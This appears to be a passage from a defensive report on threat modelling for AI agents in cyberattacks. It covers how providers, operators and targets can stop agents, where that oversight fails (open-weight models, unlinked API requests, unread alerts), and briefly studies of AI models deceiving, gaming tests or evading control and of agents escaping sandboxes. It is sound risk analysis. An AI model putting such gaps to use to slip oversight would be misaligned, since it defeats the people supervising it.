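An agent may also have less work to do than a human who starts from nothing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time by building on the progress another model had made against the same system. A hospital that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could therefore face a much shorter attack next time.

### How long intruders have in practice

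The best-known figures come from companies that sell security services. They cover the intrusions that these companies investigated or observed, which may not be typical.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports "dwell time", the time an intruder spends in a network before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, and outsiders alerted them in the rest.

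A median dwell time of 14 days is far longer than the ten-hour average in the example. If dwell times were exponentially distributed, defenders would detect roughly 4% of 20-hour attacks before they finished, and under 1% of four-hour attacks. The true chance of catching a gang in a hurry may be higher, because it is more conspicuous than spies, who try to stay hidden. But a ransom note can also end the dwell time, too late to prevent the harm.

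CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", the time between a criminal intruder's first access and their move to a second system. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

Breakout makes an intruder harder to remove, though a gang that has reached a second computer may still be hours away from locking the patient records. CrowdStrike used to recommend a "1-10-60" rule, under which the best organisations detect an intrusion within a minute, understand it within ten and eject the intruder within an hour. An organisation that only just met the one-hour limit would now eject the average criminal half an hour after breakout.

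Criminals also save time by dividing the work. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. AI isn't necessarily responsible for this speed. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, so its figures are mainly a baseline for attacks run by people.

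### Who can stop the agent

Up to three parties may be able to intervene. The provider runs the model and can suspend an account. The operator, if there is one, offers a product built on the model and can cancel the agent's access to its tools. The target can disconnect its own systems. Oversight latency depends on how quickly the provider and the operator act, and the target's response is part of target hardening.

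If the three work independently and any one of them can stop the attack, their rates add up:

1/m = 1/m(provider) + 1/m(operator) + 1/m(target)

Suppose the target takes ten hours on average, and the operator and the provider take five hours each.

| Who is watching | Combined average | Chance of stopping a 4-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 hours | 33% |
| Target and operator | 3.3 hours | 70% |
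| Target, operator and provider | 2 hours | 86% |

Adding two moderately fast overseers thus restores the original 86% without any improvement at the hospital. But the sum is valid only if each party can notice the attack on its own. If the provider acts only after the hospital phones, its five hours start after the hospital's ten, and it adds almost nothing. The parties may also all miss the same attack, such as a new kind that none of their alarms detects.

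An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer only has to finish before the target's oversight stops him. For the four-hour attack, that means a 33% chance of interruption instead of 86%, which is the difference between L4 and a fairly quick L3. The attacker gives up some capability, but perhaps not much. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

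The analyst has to avoid counting the hospital's alarms twice. In the earlier calculation, the alarms lowered the chance of success at each step. If the calculation instead includes the time the hospital takes to respond, the chance of success at each step should assume that nobody interrupts the attack.

Providers also can't always see a whole attack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' own software into one session. It can follow a whole task in its coding agent, Claude Code, but an attack through the API may look like a series of unrelated requests. Many of the riskiest requests also appear to be security tests, which a provider shouldn't interrupt.

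### How users supervise their agents

The same study analysed millions of interactions to find out how closely people watch their agents. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

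Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), and neither reason shows that they would notice a hijacking.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least 25 minutes or thereabouts in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. On the API, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

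None of this shortens the oversight latency, which excludes the user, but it can protect an honest user from a hijacker. A user who approves each action can refuse a harmful one. Once the user switches to monitoring, protection depends on D + R, as it does with any other alarm.

### Instant actions, parallel agents and unread alerts

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because it considers being able to intervene more important. But when an action is both instant and irreversible, P is zero and nobody can respond in time. The defender has to require approval beforehand (L1), take away the permission, or add a delay, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer overnight. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so requiring approval for just these would be much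 less tiresome than requiring it for everything. Actions that are harmless one at a time can also add up too quickly for anyone to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that used stolen access to AI models to make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Several agents can shorten an attack by sharing the work on one target, if the steps don't depend on one another. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that a system of cooperating agents outperformed nine of ten professional testers in a test on a university network with about 8,000 machines, and it lists parallel exploitation among the agents' advantages.

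A gang can also attack many targets at once. If it sends agents to ten hospitals and each hospital has a 33% chance of stopping its attack, about seven attacks succeed. Even at 86% each, the chance of stopping all ten is only 23%. But parallel attacks also give the provider more chances to notice. Suppose the provider takes ten hours on average to spot any one agent, but closes all ten accounts as soon as it spots the first. With ten agents to spot, the average time to the first detection falls to one hour, and the chance of stopping the four-hour attacks rises to 98%. The gang can avoid this by using accounts that the provider can't link to each other, or by using an open-weight model.

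The exponential formula also assumes that someone will respond eventually. If staff never read half of the alerts, the chance of stopping the 20-hour attack falls from 86% to 43%, and slowing the attack further could not raise it above 50%. EASI accounts for this by including separate probabilities of detection and communication. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists further conditions for effective oversight, including enough information, the power to intervene, and self-control, which fatigue can impair.

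The volume of alerts makes fatigue likely. ASIS International (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's analysts receive more than 14 million possible signs of an attack every day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 signs. CrowdStrike also found that AI agents trigger such signs at 2.5 times the human rate. Yet Kutscher advises treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, since a second group of criminals may take over within seconds.

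People can't do both without help from software. SC Media's *why human speed defense has failed* recounts that Hugging Face's first warning of the July 2026 intrusion came from its own AI-assisted detection. Letting software stop an agent without a person's approval would shorten the reaction time further, but any false alarm could then halt legitimate work, perhaps halfway through a database change. A hospital might reasonably let software immediately cut an unfamiliar program's access to the backups, where a mistaken stop would do little harm, but have it ask a person before shutting down the records system that doctors are using.

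## What trials of structured methods and brainstorming found

A driver grid, an attack tree or an STPA diagram takes more work than brainstorming, and the work is worthwhile only if it uncovers threats that people would otherwise miss. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and safety engineering, where researchers have studied how people search for ideas, causes and hazards.

### Groups produce fewer ideas than people working alone

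In a 1958 experiment at Yale University, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block found that people who worked on a problem alone produced about twice as many ideas between them as the same number of people discussing it in a group. To make the comparison, the researchers pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone into "nominal groups" of the same size as the real ones, counting duplicates once. The result contradicted the belief of Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, that people think of more ideas together than apart.

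Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming*, reviewed 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with nominal groups, in which people work alone and their ideas are then pooled. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two. They considered three explanations. People who brainstorm together may hold back ideas because they fear criticism, leave the work to others, or lose ideas while waiting to speak (production blocking).

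To separate these explanations, Diehl and Stroebe put each member of a four-person group alone in a room with a microphone. In some groups, a light showed when one member was speaking, and the others had to wait until it went out. These groups produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time, even when the members couldn't hear one another. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), which looks back on three decades of such research, also identifies this blocking as the major cause.

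When six people talk for an hour, each has ten minutes to speak on average. If they spend that hour writing alone, the team gets six hours of uninterrupted work. A company that brainstorms threats to its agents should therefore ask everyone to write a list before the discussion starts.

These experiments don't show that structured methods work, because the people working alone had no more structure than the groups. Most of the problems were also open-ended, such as how to attract more tourists. Researchers could count the ideas and rate their quality, but without a list of correct answers, they couldn't tell which important ideas were missing.

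### Readers don't notice missing branches

A written structure can make omissions harder to notice. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree listed reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often the problems in each branch would keep a car from starting.

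Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three causes and 8% to "all other problems". If people with the shortened tree had noticed what was missing, they would have attributed about 47% to "all other problems". They attributed only 14% to it and assigned most of the difference to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

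The experiment measured how complete people thought the tree was. Fischhoff and his colleagues didn't ask participants to search for missing causes, and participants might have done better if asked. But anyone who approves a threat model is in much the same position. The example grid, for instance, has no driver for untrusted input, and a manager who sees a neat table of 256 combinations may not ask what it leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick's category N+1, "other", covers the missing scenarios, but this result suggests that people will give it too low a probability.

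Structure can therefore make a list longer but also make its readers overconfident. Collecting participants' own lists before they see the grid can limit this overconfidence. Any item on those lists that doesn't fit a combination in the grid may reveal a missing driver.

### HAZOP and STPA on the same fertiliser plant

Comparisons of hazard analysis methods are more relevant to the question, because an accident provides at least one correct answer to check the results against. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a comparison that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. The comparison covered the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide and has both automated and human controls.

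Before the plant opened, a team of specialists carried out a HAZOP, the guide-word method, and recommended 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team hadn't identified that a valve supplying gas to a seal needed to close when one unit, the methanator, shut down.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members had over a decade of experience with STPA, knew nothing about the fire, and used only information available before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found ordinary faults such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the measures that would have prevented it.

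The HAZOP results also included too little about missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, and automation that works in every case but one. The appointment website analysed earlier had some of the same problems, such as an alarm that counted errors instead of lost bookings. The comparison is therefore more relevant to agents than it might seem from the chemistry involved.

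But the choice of case favoured STPA. The researchers compared the methods on an incident that the HAZOP team had already failed to predict, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. If each method predicted 70% of incidents, independently of the other, then among the incidents HAZOP missed, STPA would have predicted 70% and HAZOP none, even though the methods were equally good. A fairer measure would be the share of all later incidents that each method had predicted.

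Another weakness is that the STPA team worked after the fire, and someone who knew about it may have influenced which part of the plant the team examined. Leveson, who created STPA, doesn't report how many recommendations the analysis produced, which matters because a useful warning can get lost in a very long list. She acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. She also says that many published comparisons are biased against STPA because they compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners.

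STPA's developers report a similar result from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body for the electricity industry, where expert teams applied several methods to a real nuclear plant design. The analysts hadn't been told about an event that had happened at the plant, and only STPA found its cause. This supports the fertiliser result, but it is again a single event, reported by people with an interest in the method.

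### Whether ordinary staff can use the methods

Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, taught STPA to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fifty-nine people took part in a series of six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum. Their experience ranged from summer jobs to more than 20 years in the profession. This range matters because a method that works only for experts with ten years of practice would be of little use to most companies that deploy agents.

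The staff found real control-system design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Everyone who attended all the sessions met the learning objectives, and some of the best performers were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that STPA's developers criticise. Thomas and colleagues also report that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results, which would answer the complaint that every brainstorming group produces a different list.

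The evidence for these findings is fairly weak. No comparison group spent the same length of time analyzing the same systems with another method, and much of the feedback came from opinion surveys. The participants had a skilled facilitator, and Thomas, who led the project, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The commission's staff wrote that they didn't yet understand what determines the quality of an STPA analysis and needed experience on a real project.

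Controlled studies of security methods leave the same gap. Riccardo Scandariato and colleagues asked students to apply STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat to software, and found that the students overlooked many threats. Katja Tuma and Scandariato later compared two versions of STRIDE. Neither study had a group that simply brainstormed, so neither shows whether the checklist helped.

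### Climate scenarios and actual emissions

Scenarios can also be checked against what happened later, and climate research has the longest record for doing this. Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues compared four generations of published climate scenarios with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990 in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (2021). Emissions stayed fairly close to the medium scenarios of each generation.

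The rapid growth in emissions that Schweizer had noted slowed in the 2010s, which brought emissions back towards the middle of the range. A short run of unusual incidents could similarly mislead anyone who checks scenarios for AI agents after a single year.

Actual emissions can also easily stay within the range when the scenarios run from very low to very high. Errors in the Kaya factors can cancel out, so a scenario can have the right total for the wrong reasons. Such errors would matter more in threat scenarios. A hospital that prepared for a stolen password but was attacked through an unpatched server would have the wrong defence, even if it had estimated the damage correctly.

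### How Polyscene generates its scenarios

Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, produces sequences of events instead of combinations of levels. An analyst first writes a model of the subject that lists the actors, what each wants, the actions they can take, and each action's conditions and effects. The model also contains the starting situation and the drivers that distinguish one outcome from another.

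The program then searches all sequences of events up to a chosen length, five in the main examples. It rejects a sequence if an actor does something that serves none of its aims, if the events are unconnected, or if two incompatible facts are true at once. It also rejects a sequence whose outcome the organisation already expected or has no effect on what the organisation cares about. It returns one of the remaining sequences for each distinct outcome.

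Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the oil company Shell's planning before the 1973 oil crisis. With up to three events, the model allows 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens. The program rejects ten because they contain a war or a split among the oil producers that has no consequences, and two more because they leave the importing country's ability to buy oil unchanged. The remaining two are a war that leads to an embargo, and a split among the producers followed by economic growth.

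The program doesn't favor familiar outcomes, unlike a workshop, where participants typically write three to five stories. It also doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood. An analyst can rerun it when the situation changes, but it can't produce an event that is missing from the model.

### Three wars in the set, and how much hindsight helped

For their main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. The program returned eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of the five had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) had not. None of the ten pairs that the program kept at peace had fought.

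Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have included all three wars 2.2% of the time. But the model had already used news reports from the last week of 2020 to classify seven of the pairs as tense or hostile, and those seven included all three wars. Picking five of those seven at random would have included all three wars 29% of the time, so the program's search added much less than the 2.2% figure suggests.

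To keep later knowledge out, Abdelwahed and colleagues set the thresholds for tension and hostility using weeks in 2020 and gave the program no news from after the starting date. But they wrote the model after the wars had happened, so hindsight could have influenced it in other ways, most importantly through the choice of countries. The world has almost 200 countries, so a set of six that includes all the parties to three later wars is unlikely to be an accident.

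The looser definition of war in the later check also helped. The model counted a pair as in conflict at the start only if there were at least 280 reported uses of force by each side in a week. For the later check, Abdelwahed and colleagues counted any case in which each side struck the other's forces or territory. Iran and the United States qualified with an exchange from 22 to 24 June 2025.

The scenarios' routes to war were less accurate than their outcomes. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Russia makes demands and later masses its forces and attacks, as it did in reality. In between, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, but Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. The scenario would have helped a planner decide which war to prepare for, but partly misled them about which early events to watch for.

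### Correct outcomes with the wrong causes

In the second test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled four shipping routes as of the same date. They considered three outcomes for each route: whether it would close, whether container ships would divert, and whether a manufacturer would have to stop production.

| Route | What happened by January 2026 | Was the outcome in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | A ship blocked the canal in March 2021 | Yes, but the model's thresholds were based on this event |
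| Suez Canal | Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 because of attacks | Yes, but with a blocked canal as the cause |
| Suez Canal | European factories stopped production in January 2024 | No |
| Panama Canal | Drought led one shipping line to send cargo by rail | Yes, but with a blockage as the cause and a sea route as the response |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024 and closed the port | Yes |
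| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | – |

Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the March 2021 blockage as a success, because they used it to define a closed route in their model. Their list of routes may also reflect hindsight. Suez, Panama and Hormuz are obvious choices, but few analysts in January 2021 would have included Baltimore, so its presence suggests that the authors had the bridge accident in mind.

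The missed production stops show how the limit on length can hide the most costly outcomes. In the model, a factory stops only after it has suffered a disruption and three late deliveries and used up its stock, which takes more than five events. Allowing seven events produced the same three outcomes for Suez, so analysts may need to change the model as well as the limit. A scenario for an AI agent could have the same problem if its author stops at the theft of a password, before reaching the locked records.

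Abdelwahed and colleagues rightly present these comparisons as illustrations rather than a separate test. The comparisons show that a program can turn a good model into a short and varied list of outcomes, but not that someone in January 2021 would have written that model.

### Language models as scenario writers

Language models need no formal model of the subject and can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that the scenarios read smoothly but often contain contradictions. In *From Output to Process*, Morozumi and Hayashi (2025) tested how often such scenarios match real events. They used CrossConnect, a system that had matched 28 people for discussions organised with a Japanese broadcaster. Its developer had recorded what went wrong.

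Morozumi and Hayashi gave 23 models the same description of the system and asked each for 25 scenarios. They did this three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios. An expert then judged whether each scenario matched a recorded incident and whether it was usable. To check for consistency, the expert judged 173 of them again three months later and gave the same answer about matches in 98.8% of cases.

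The share of scenarios that matched an incident ranged from 9.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 58.2% for a version of Meta's Llama 4. The share of unusable scenarios ranged from zero to about half. Morozumi and Hayashi measured variety only by vocabulary range, sentence complexity and density of technical terms. None of these was meaningfully related to the share of scenarios that matched an incident.

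The main result is the share of *scenarios* that matched, not the share of *incidents* found. A model that describes the same software bug in 15 of 25 scenarios scores 60%, although it has found one incident. A model that describes five different incidents once each scores 20%, but its list would be far more useful for threat scenarios.

Vague scenarios can also score well. Morozumi and Hayashi credit the top model with finding a real fault, but its scenario was only that the matching algorithm had a bug and didn't produce the expected results. That could be true of almost any software. The judgement of what was too general also seems inconsistent. The expert rejected a scenario about the developer's insecure home Wi-Fi as a generic risk, but Morozumi and Hayashi praise one about malware on the developer's home computer.

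### Starting from the system or from a list of risks

Morozumi and Hayashi also compared how the models approached the task, using the reasoning logs they could read for eight of them. Some models broke the system into its people, data and technology, then identified what could go wrong with each. Others started from categories of risk and filled them in, or started from loose ideas and then fitted them to the system. The figures below average the published results for each approach.

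| Approach | Models | Average share of scenarios that matched an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the parts of the system | 5 | 47% |
| Starts from categories of risk | 12 | 38% |
| Starts from loose ideas | 6 | 22% |

This result appears to favor structure over brainstorming, particularly the kind of structure that STPA uses, but Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge that the reasoning may be circular. For the other 15 models, they inferred the approach from the scenarios themselves. A model that wrote specific scenarios was therefore more likely to count as one that started from the system, and specific scenarios were also more likely to match an incident.

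Comparing only the eight models with logs avoids most of the circularity and gives the same order, at 48%, 37% and 31%. However, the three that started from the system were all versions of Google's Gemini, so the difference could come from how Google trained its models. Also, only one model started from loose ideas. A better experiment would instruct the same model to use each approach in turn, which Morozumi and Hayashi suggest as future work.

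Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, generated scenarios for testing whether AI models deceive people, manipulate tests or evade control. They built variety into the process instead of measuring it afterwards. A person wrote two or three examples for each of 25 combinations of risk and situation type. One AI model then wrote new scenarios without seeing those already accepted, so that it wouldn't produce minor variations on them. A second model checked each draft for realism and compared it with the earlier ones.

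The comparison covered both meaning and plot. A scenario about a bank and one about a laboratory may seem different, but they test much the same thing if both depend on the monitoring being offline. The process produced more than 1,000 scenarios. An analyst could check a working set in the same way, since a gang attacking a hospital and a gang attacking a school may be a single scenario with different names.

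The variety is still limited, because every scenario belongs to one of seven categories of risk that people chose in advance, and Kumarage and colleagues don't claim that the categories are complete. They used the scenarios to test 11 AI models, which showed signs of the risks in 14% to 73% of cases. Those results don't show whether the scenarios included dangers that a human group would have missed.

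### How much of this applies to AI agents

The findings about people probably apply with little change when the scenarios are about AI agents. Production blocking comes from taking turns to speak, so it should affect security engineers as much as students. People may be even worse at noticing missing branches when the subject is agents, because mechanics have seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start, but nobody has comparable experience with misused agents.

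The STPA results apply best to unintended harm, since the accidents at both the fertiliser plant and the nuclear plant involved no attacker. CrossConnect's incidents included software bugs, and its developer wasn't defending against a criminal who could read the list of scenarios and choose something else. The wars in the Polyscene test involved opponents who responded to each other, but only through actions the analysts had already written into the model.

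None of these studies compared a driver grid with brainstorming, so the evidence for the grid is indirect. A fair comparison would have to give both methods equal time. A team that spends a week on a grid will probably find more threats than a team that brainstorms for an afternoon, but it might have found just as many if its members had spent the week writing lists alone.

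## Setting up a fair test against recorded incidents

Recorded incidents offer a more direct test of the example grid than experiments on car mechanics or fertiliser plants. An analyst measures a scenario set's coverage, which is the share of these real attacks and accidents that the set would have included. Coverage is informative only if the set could have missed many of them. The full grid of 256 combinations includes every incident that fits the drivers, so its high coverage would be uninformative.

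### The available records

The record that comes closest to covering the misuse of agents is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website by the security writer Daniel Miessler. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. Miessler grades the evidence for each attack as confirmed (146 attacks), strong (110) or suspected (33). A confirmed case needs a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as the provider's logs.

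Most of these attacks didn't involve an agent. In 197 of them, the AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice for a phone scam. The AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. Those 92 attacks are the natural ones to test the grid against. The totals keep changing, and *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) gave slightly lower figures, so a tester should keep a dated copy of the list.

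The AI Incident Database is much broader and includes robotaxi crashes, deepfakes and invented legal citations. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) counted 691 entries in June 2024, and two years later there were 1,505. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but only 11 were in its group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same database's incidents by cause and harm, so it isn't an independent source.

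The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is the largest record, with about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. Software collects the entries from the news, and they include "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. One recent entry is a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. A tester would have to discard most of the entries before coding the rest.

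Two other records cover unintended harm better. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a timeline of agents that escaped their isolated workspaces, exceeded their instructions or acted without authorisation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events, 92 of which were safety failures with no adversary. It also separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations, and only 184 of the events had real consequences. A test of threat scenarios should use real incidents, because a researcher's demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone would choose it.

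### What the records miss

All these records depend on someone noticing an incident and publishing it. Only 57 of the 289 attacks on Miessler's list have two or more independent publishers. Anthropic alone studied 832 accounts from a single year that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Accounts and attacks are different units, but the contrast suggests that providers see much that never becomes a public incident.

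A comparison in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many incidents the databases miss. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, the AI Incident Database had 16 and AIAAIC, a similar collection, had 20. Only six appeared in both, so the AI Incident Database had 30% of AIAAIC's cases. If it also had 30% of all such cases, there would be about 16 ÷ 0.3 = 53 in total, and the two databases together would have 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both databases rely on news coverage and tend to find the same famous cases.

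The gaps can also distort each driver differently. Providers can see misuse of their own models but not of an open-weight model on a criminal's computer, so L4 attacks are probably underreported. A target with good monitoring (H3) is more likely to discover an intrusion than one without. Companies may also prefer not to publicise accidents. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that accident data is politically difficult because it is relevant to product liability as well as safety.

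An editor's interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton explains that the large group of incidents from Kosovo in the summer of 2026 came partly from his decision to search the local press. If a tester draws cases from a single record, the sample will reflect its editor's choices.

A better approach is to draw incidents at random from at least one record of attacks and one of unintended harm. Otherwise, the test may leave out whole categories of incidents. Kumar and colleagues found this problem in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Its cases involve only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, and an attacker triggers every case.

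### Four questions, from easiest to hardest

Coders should be able to assign each incident a level on all four drivers. If they can't, the fault may be in the record, because the report lacks the information, or in the grid, because no level fits. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or whether an agent was running in the background, so they distinguished only low and high autonomy. Oversight latency, which has four levels in the example grid, will often be the hardest driver to code.

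Coders should write "unknown" instead of guessing. The analyst can then calculate the coverage twice, once with the most favourable level for each unknown and once with the least favourable. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with disputed cases, and found that 27% to 42% of the events in which the agent itself acted involved real harm, depending on how they resolved the disputes.

**Does its combination survive the consistency check?** Rules A and B keep 210 of the 256 combinations, or 82%. If incidents were spread evenly over the grid, about ten out of 12 would survive even if the analyst had deleted 46 combinations at random, so survival is weak evidence for the rules. A failure is much more informative, because one well-documented incident with a pair of levels that the rules exclude is enough to show that the pair is possible.

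**Is it in the working set?** An incident counts only if all four of its levels match one of the 18 combinations that the analyst chose to write out in full. This question tests the choice of scenarios, whereas the previous one tests only the deletions.

Two attacks with the same four levels can unfold very differently. For example, one gang might lock a hospital's records while another steals card numbers from a shop. A reasonable rule would therefore also require the attacker's way in, the access gained and the final harm to match the written scenario, in that order. For unintended harm, the rule could require the same unsafe action, the same reason nobody corrected it and the same loss.

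Matching the outcome alone isn't enough, because a scenario can have the right outcome but the wrong cause, as Polyscene's Suez scenario did. The analyst should mix the working set with scenarios written for other combinations, so that the person judging the match doesn't know which scenarios belong to the set.

### Loose matching makes almost any set look good

A tester who finds fewer exact matches than hoped may be tempted to count near misses. The table shows what share of possible combinations would match if near misses counted, for the two sets that contain every pair of levels.

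| Matching rule | 16 combinations, unfiltered grid of 256 | 18 combinations, the 210 left by Rules A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 6% | 9% |
| At least three of four | 81% | 86% |
| At least two of four | 100% | 100% |

The 16 combinations in the unfiltered grid contain every pair of levels, so each of the 256 possible combinations matches at least one of them on two or more levels. The 16 and their 192 neighbours, or 208 of the 256, match on at least three. Coverage of 81% under the looser rule would therefore be no better than if the incidents were spread at random across the 256 combinations.

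Near misses can also differ too much from the incident to help a defender. The attack on the regional hospital (T3-L3-I3-H2) would count as a match for T1-L3-I3-H2, but a hospital that had prepared for a read-only agent might have done nothing to protect its backups.

Matching on other features can also mislead. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) considers how a company could find past incidents relevant to its own AI systems. Searching by the vendor's name returns many irrelevant incidents for a popular model and misses similar incidents that involved a different one. The paper describes a method that scores the similarity between short descriptions of what each system was for. This is more sensible, but a tester who used it for threat scenarios would still have to choose a similarity threshold, and should do so before seeing the results.

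Exact matching also needs a benchmark. A set of 18 combinations chosen at random from the 210 has an 18 ÷ 210 = 8.6% chance of matching any particular incident that satisfies the rules, so it would match about one of 12 on average, even if the incidents cluster in the grid. If all 12 have different combinations, a random set has about a 7% chance of matching three or more and about a 1% chance of matching four or more. Four exact matches would therefore be reasonable evidence that the analyst had chosen well, even though they cover only 33% of the incidents.

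Beating a random set would show little, since nobody would choose scenarios that way in practice. A more useful comparison is with 18 scenarios from a brainstorming group that had the same amount of time. Coders could assign levels to both lists and match them to the same incidents. A scenario that matches no incident shouldn't count as wrong, because the harm may not have happened yet or may have gone unreported.

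### How much 12 incidents can show

Suppose that a method includes ten out of 12 incidents, a coverage of 83%. The coverage over a much larger number of similar incidents could be quite different. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Kumar and colleagues also use. If p is the observed share and n is the number of incidents, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

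For 10 out of 12 incidents, this gives an interval of 55% to 95%, so the true coverage could be barely more than half or nearly complete. With 100 out of 120, the observed share would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 76% to 89%.

Even these intervals assume that the incidents are independent, which they often aren't. Several may come from one security company's investigation or involve one criminal group. In one part of their registry, Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of events had caused real harm, with a Wilson interval of 20–29%. When they allowed for events reported by the same source, the interval widened to 15–38%. Neither interval corrects for incidents that nobody reported.

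Comparing two methods is harder still, because only the incidents that one includes and the other misses can show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of these incidents would be equally likely to favour either one, and six would all favour the same method about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). To meet the usual 5% standard, the grid would therefore have to include at least six incidents that brainstorming missed, and six would be enough only if brainstorming included none that the grid missed. If brainstorming included one such incident, the grid would need eight, and if it included two, the grid would need all ten of the others.

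### The chance that the next incident is new

Another question is whether the incidents so far give a good idea of the next one. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate for problems like this, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen is roughly:

n₁ ÷ N

Here N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If seven of 12 incidents have a combination that no other incident shares, the chance that the next incident has an unseen combination is about 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. This is because if we set aside each incident in turn and looked for its combination among the other 11, we would fail to find it in seven of the 12 cases.

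An estimate of 58% would be a strong argument against writing scenarios only for attacks that have already happened, because the next incident would more likely than not have a new combination of drivers. But the estimate wouldn't show that the grid had chosen the right new combinations. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the drivers, since using more levels leaves more combinations with only one incident.

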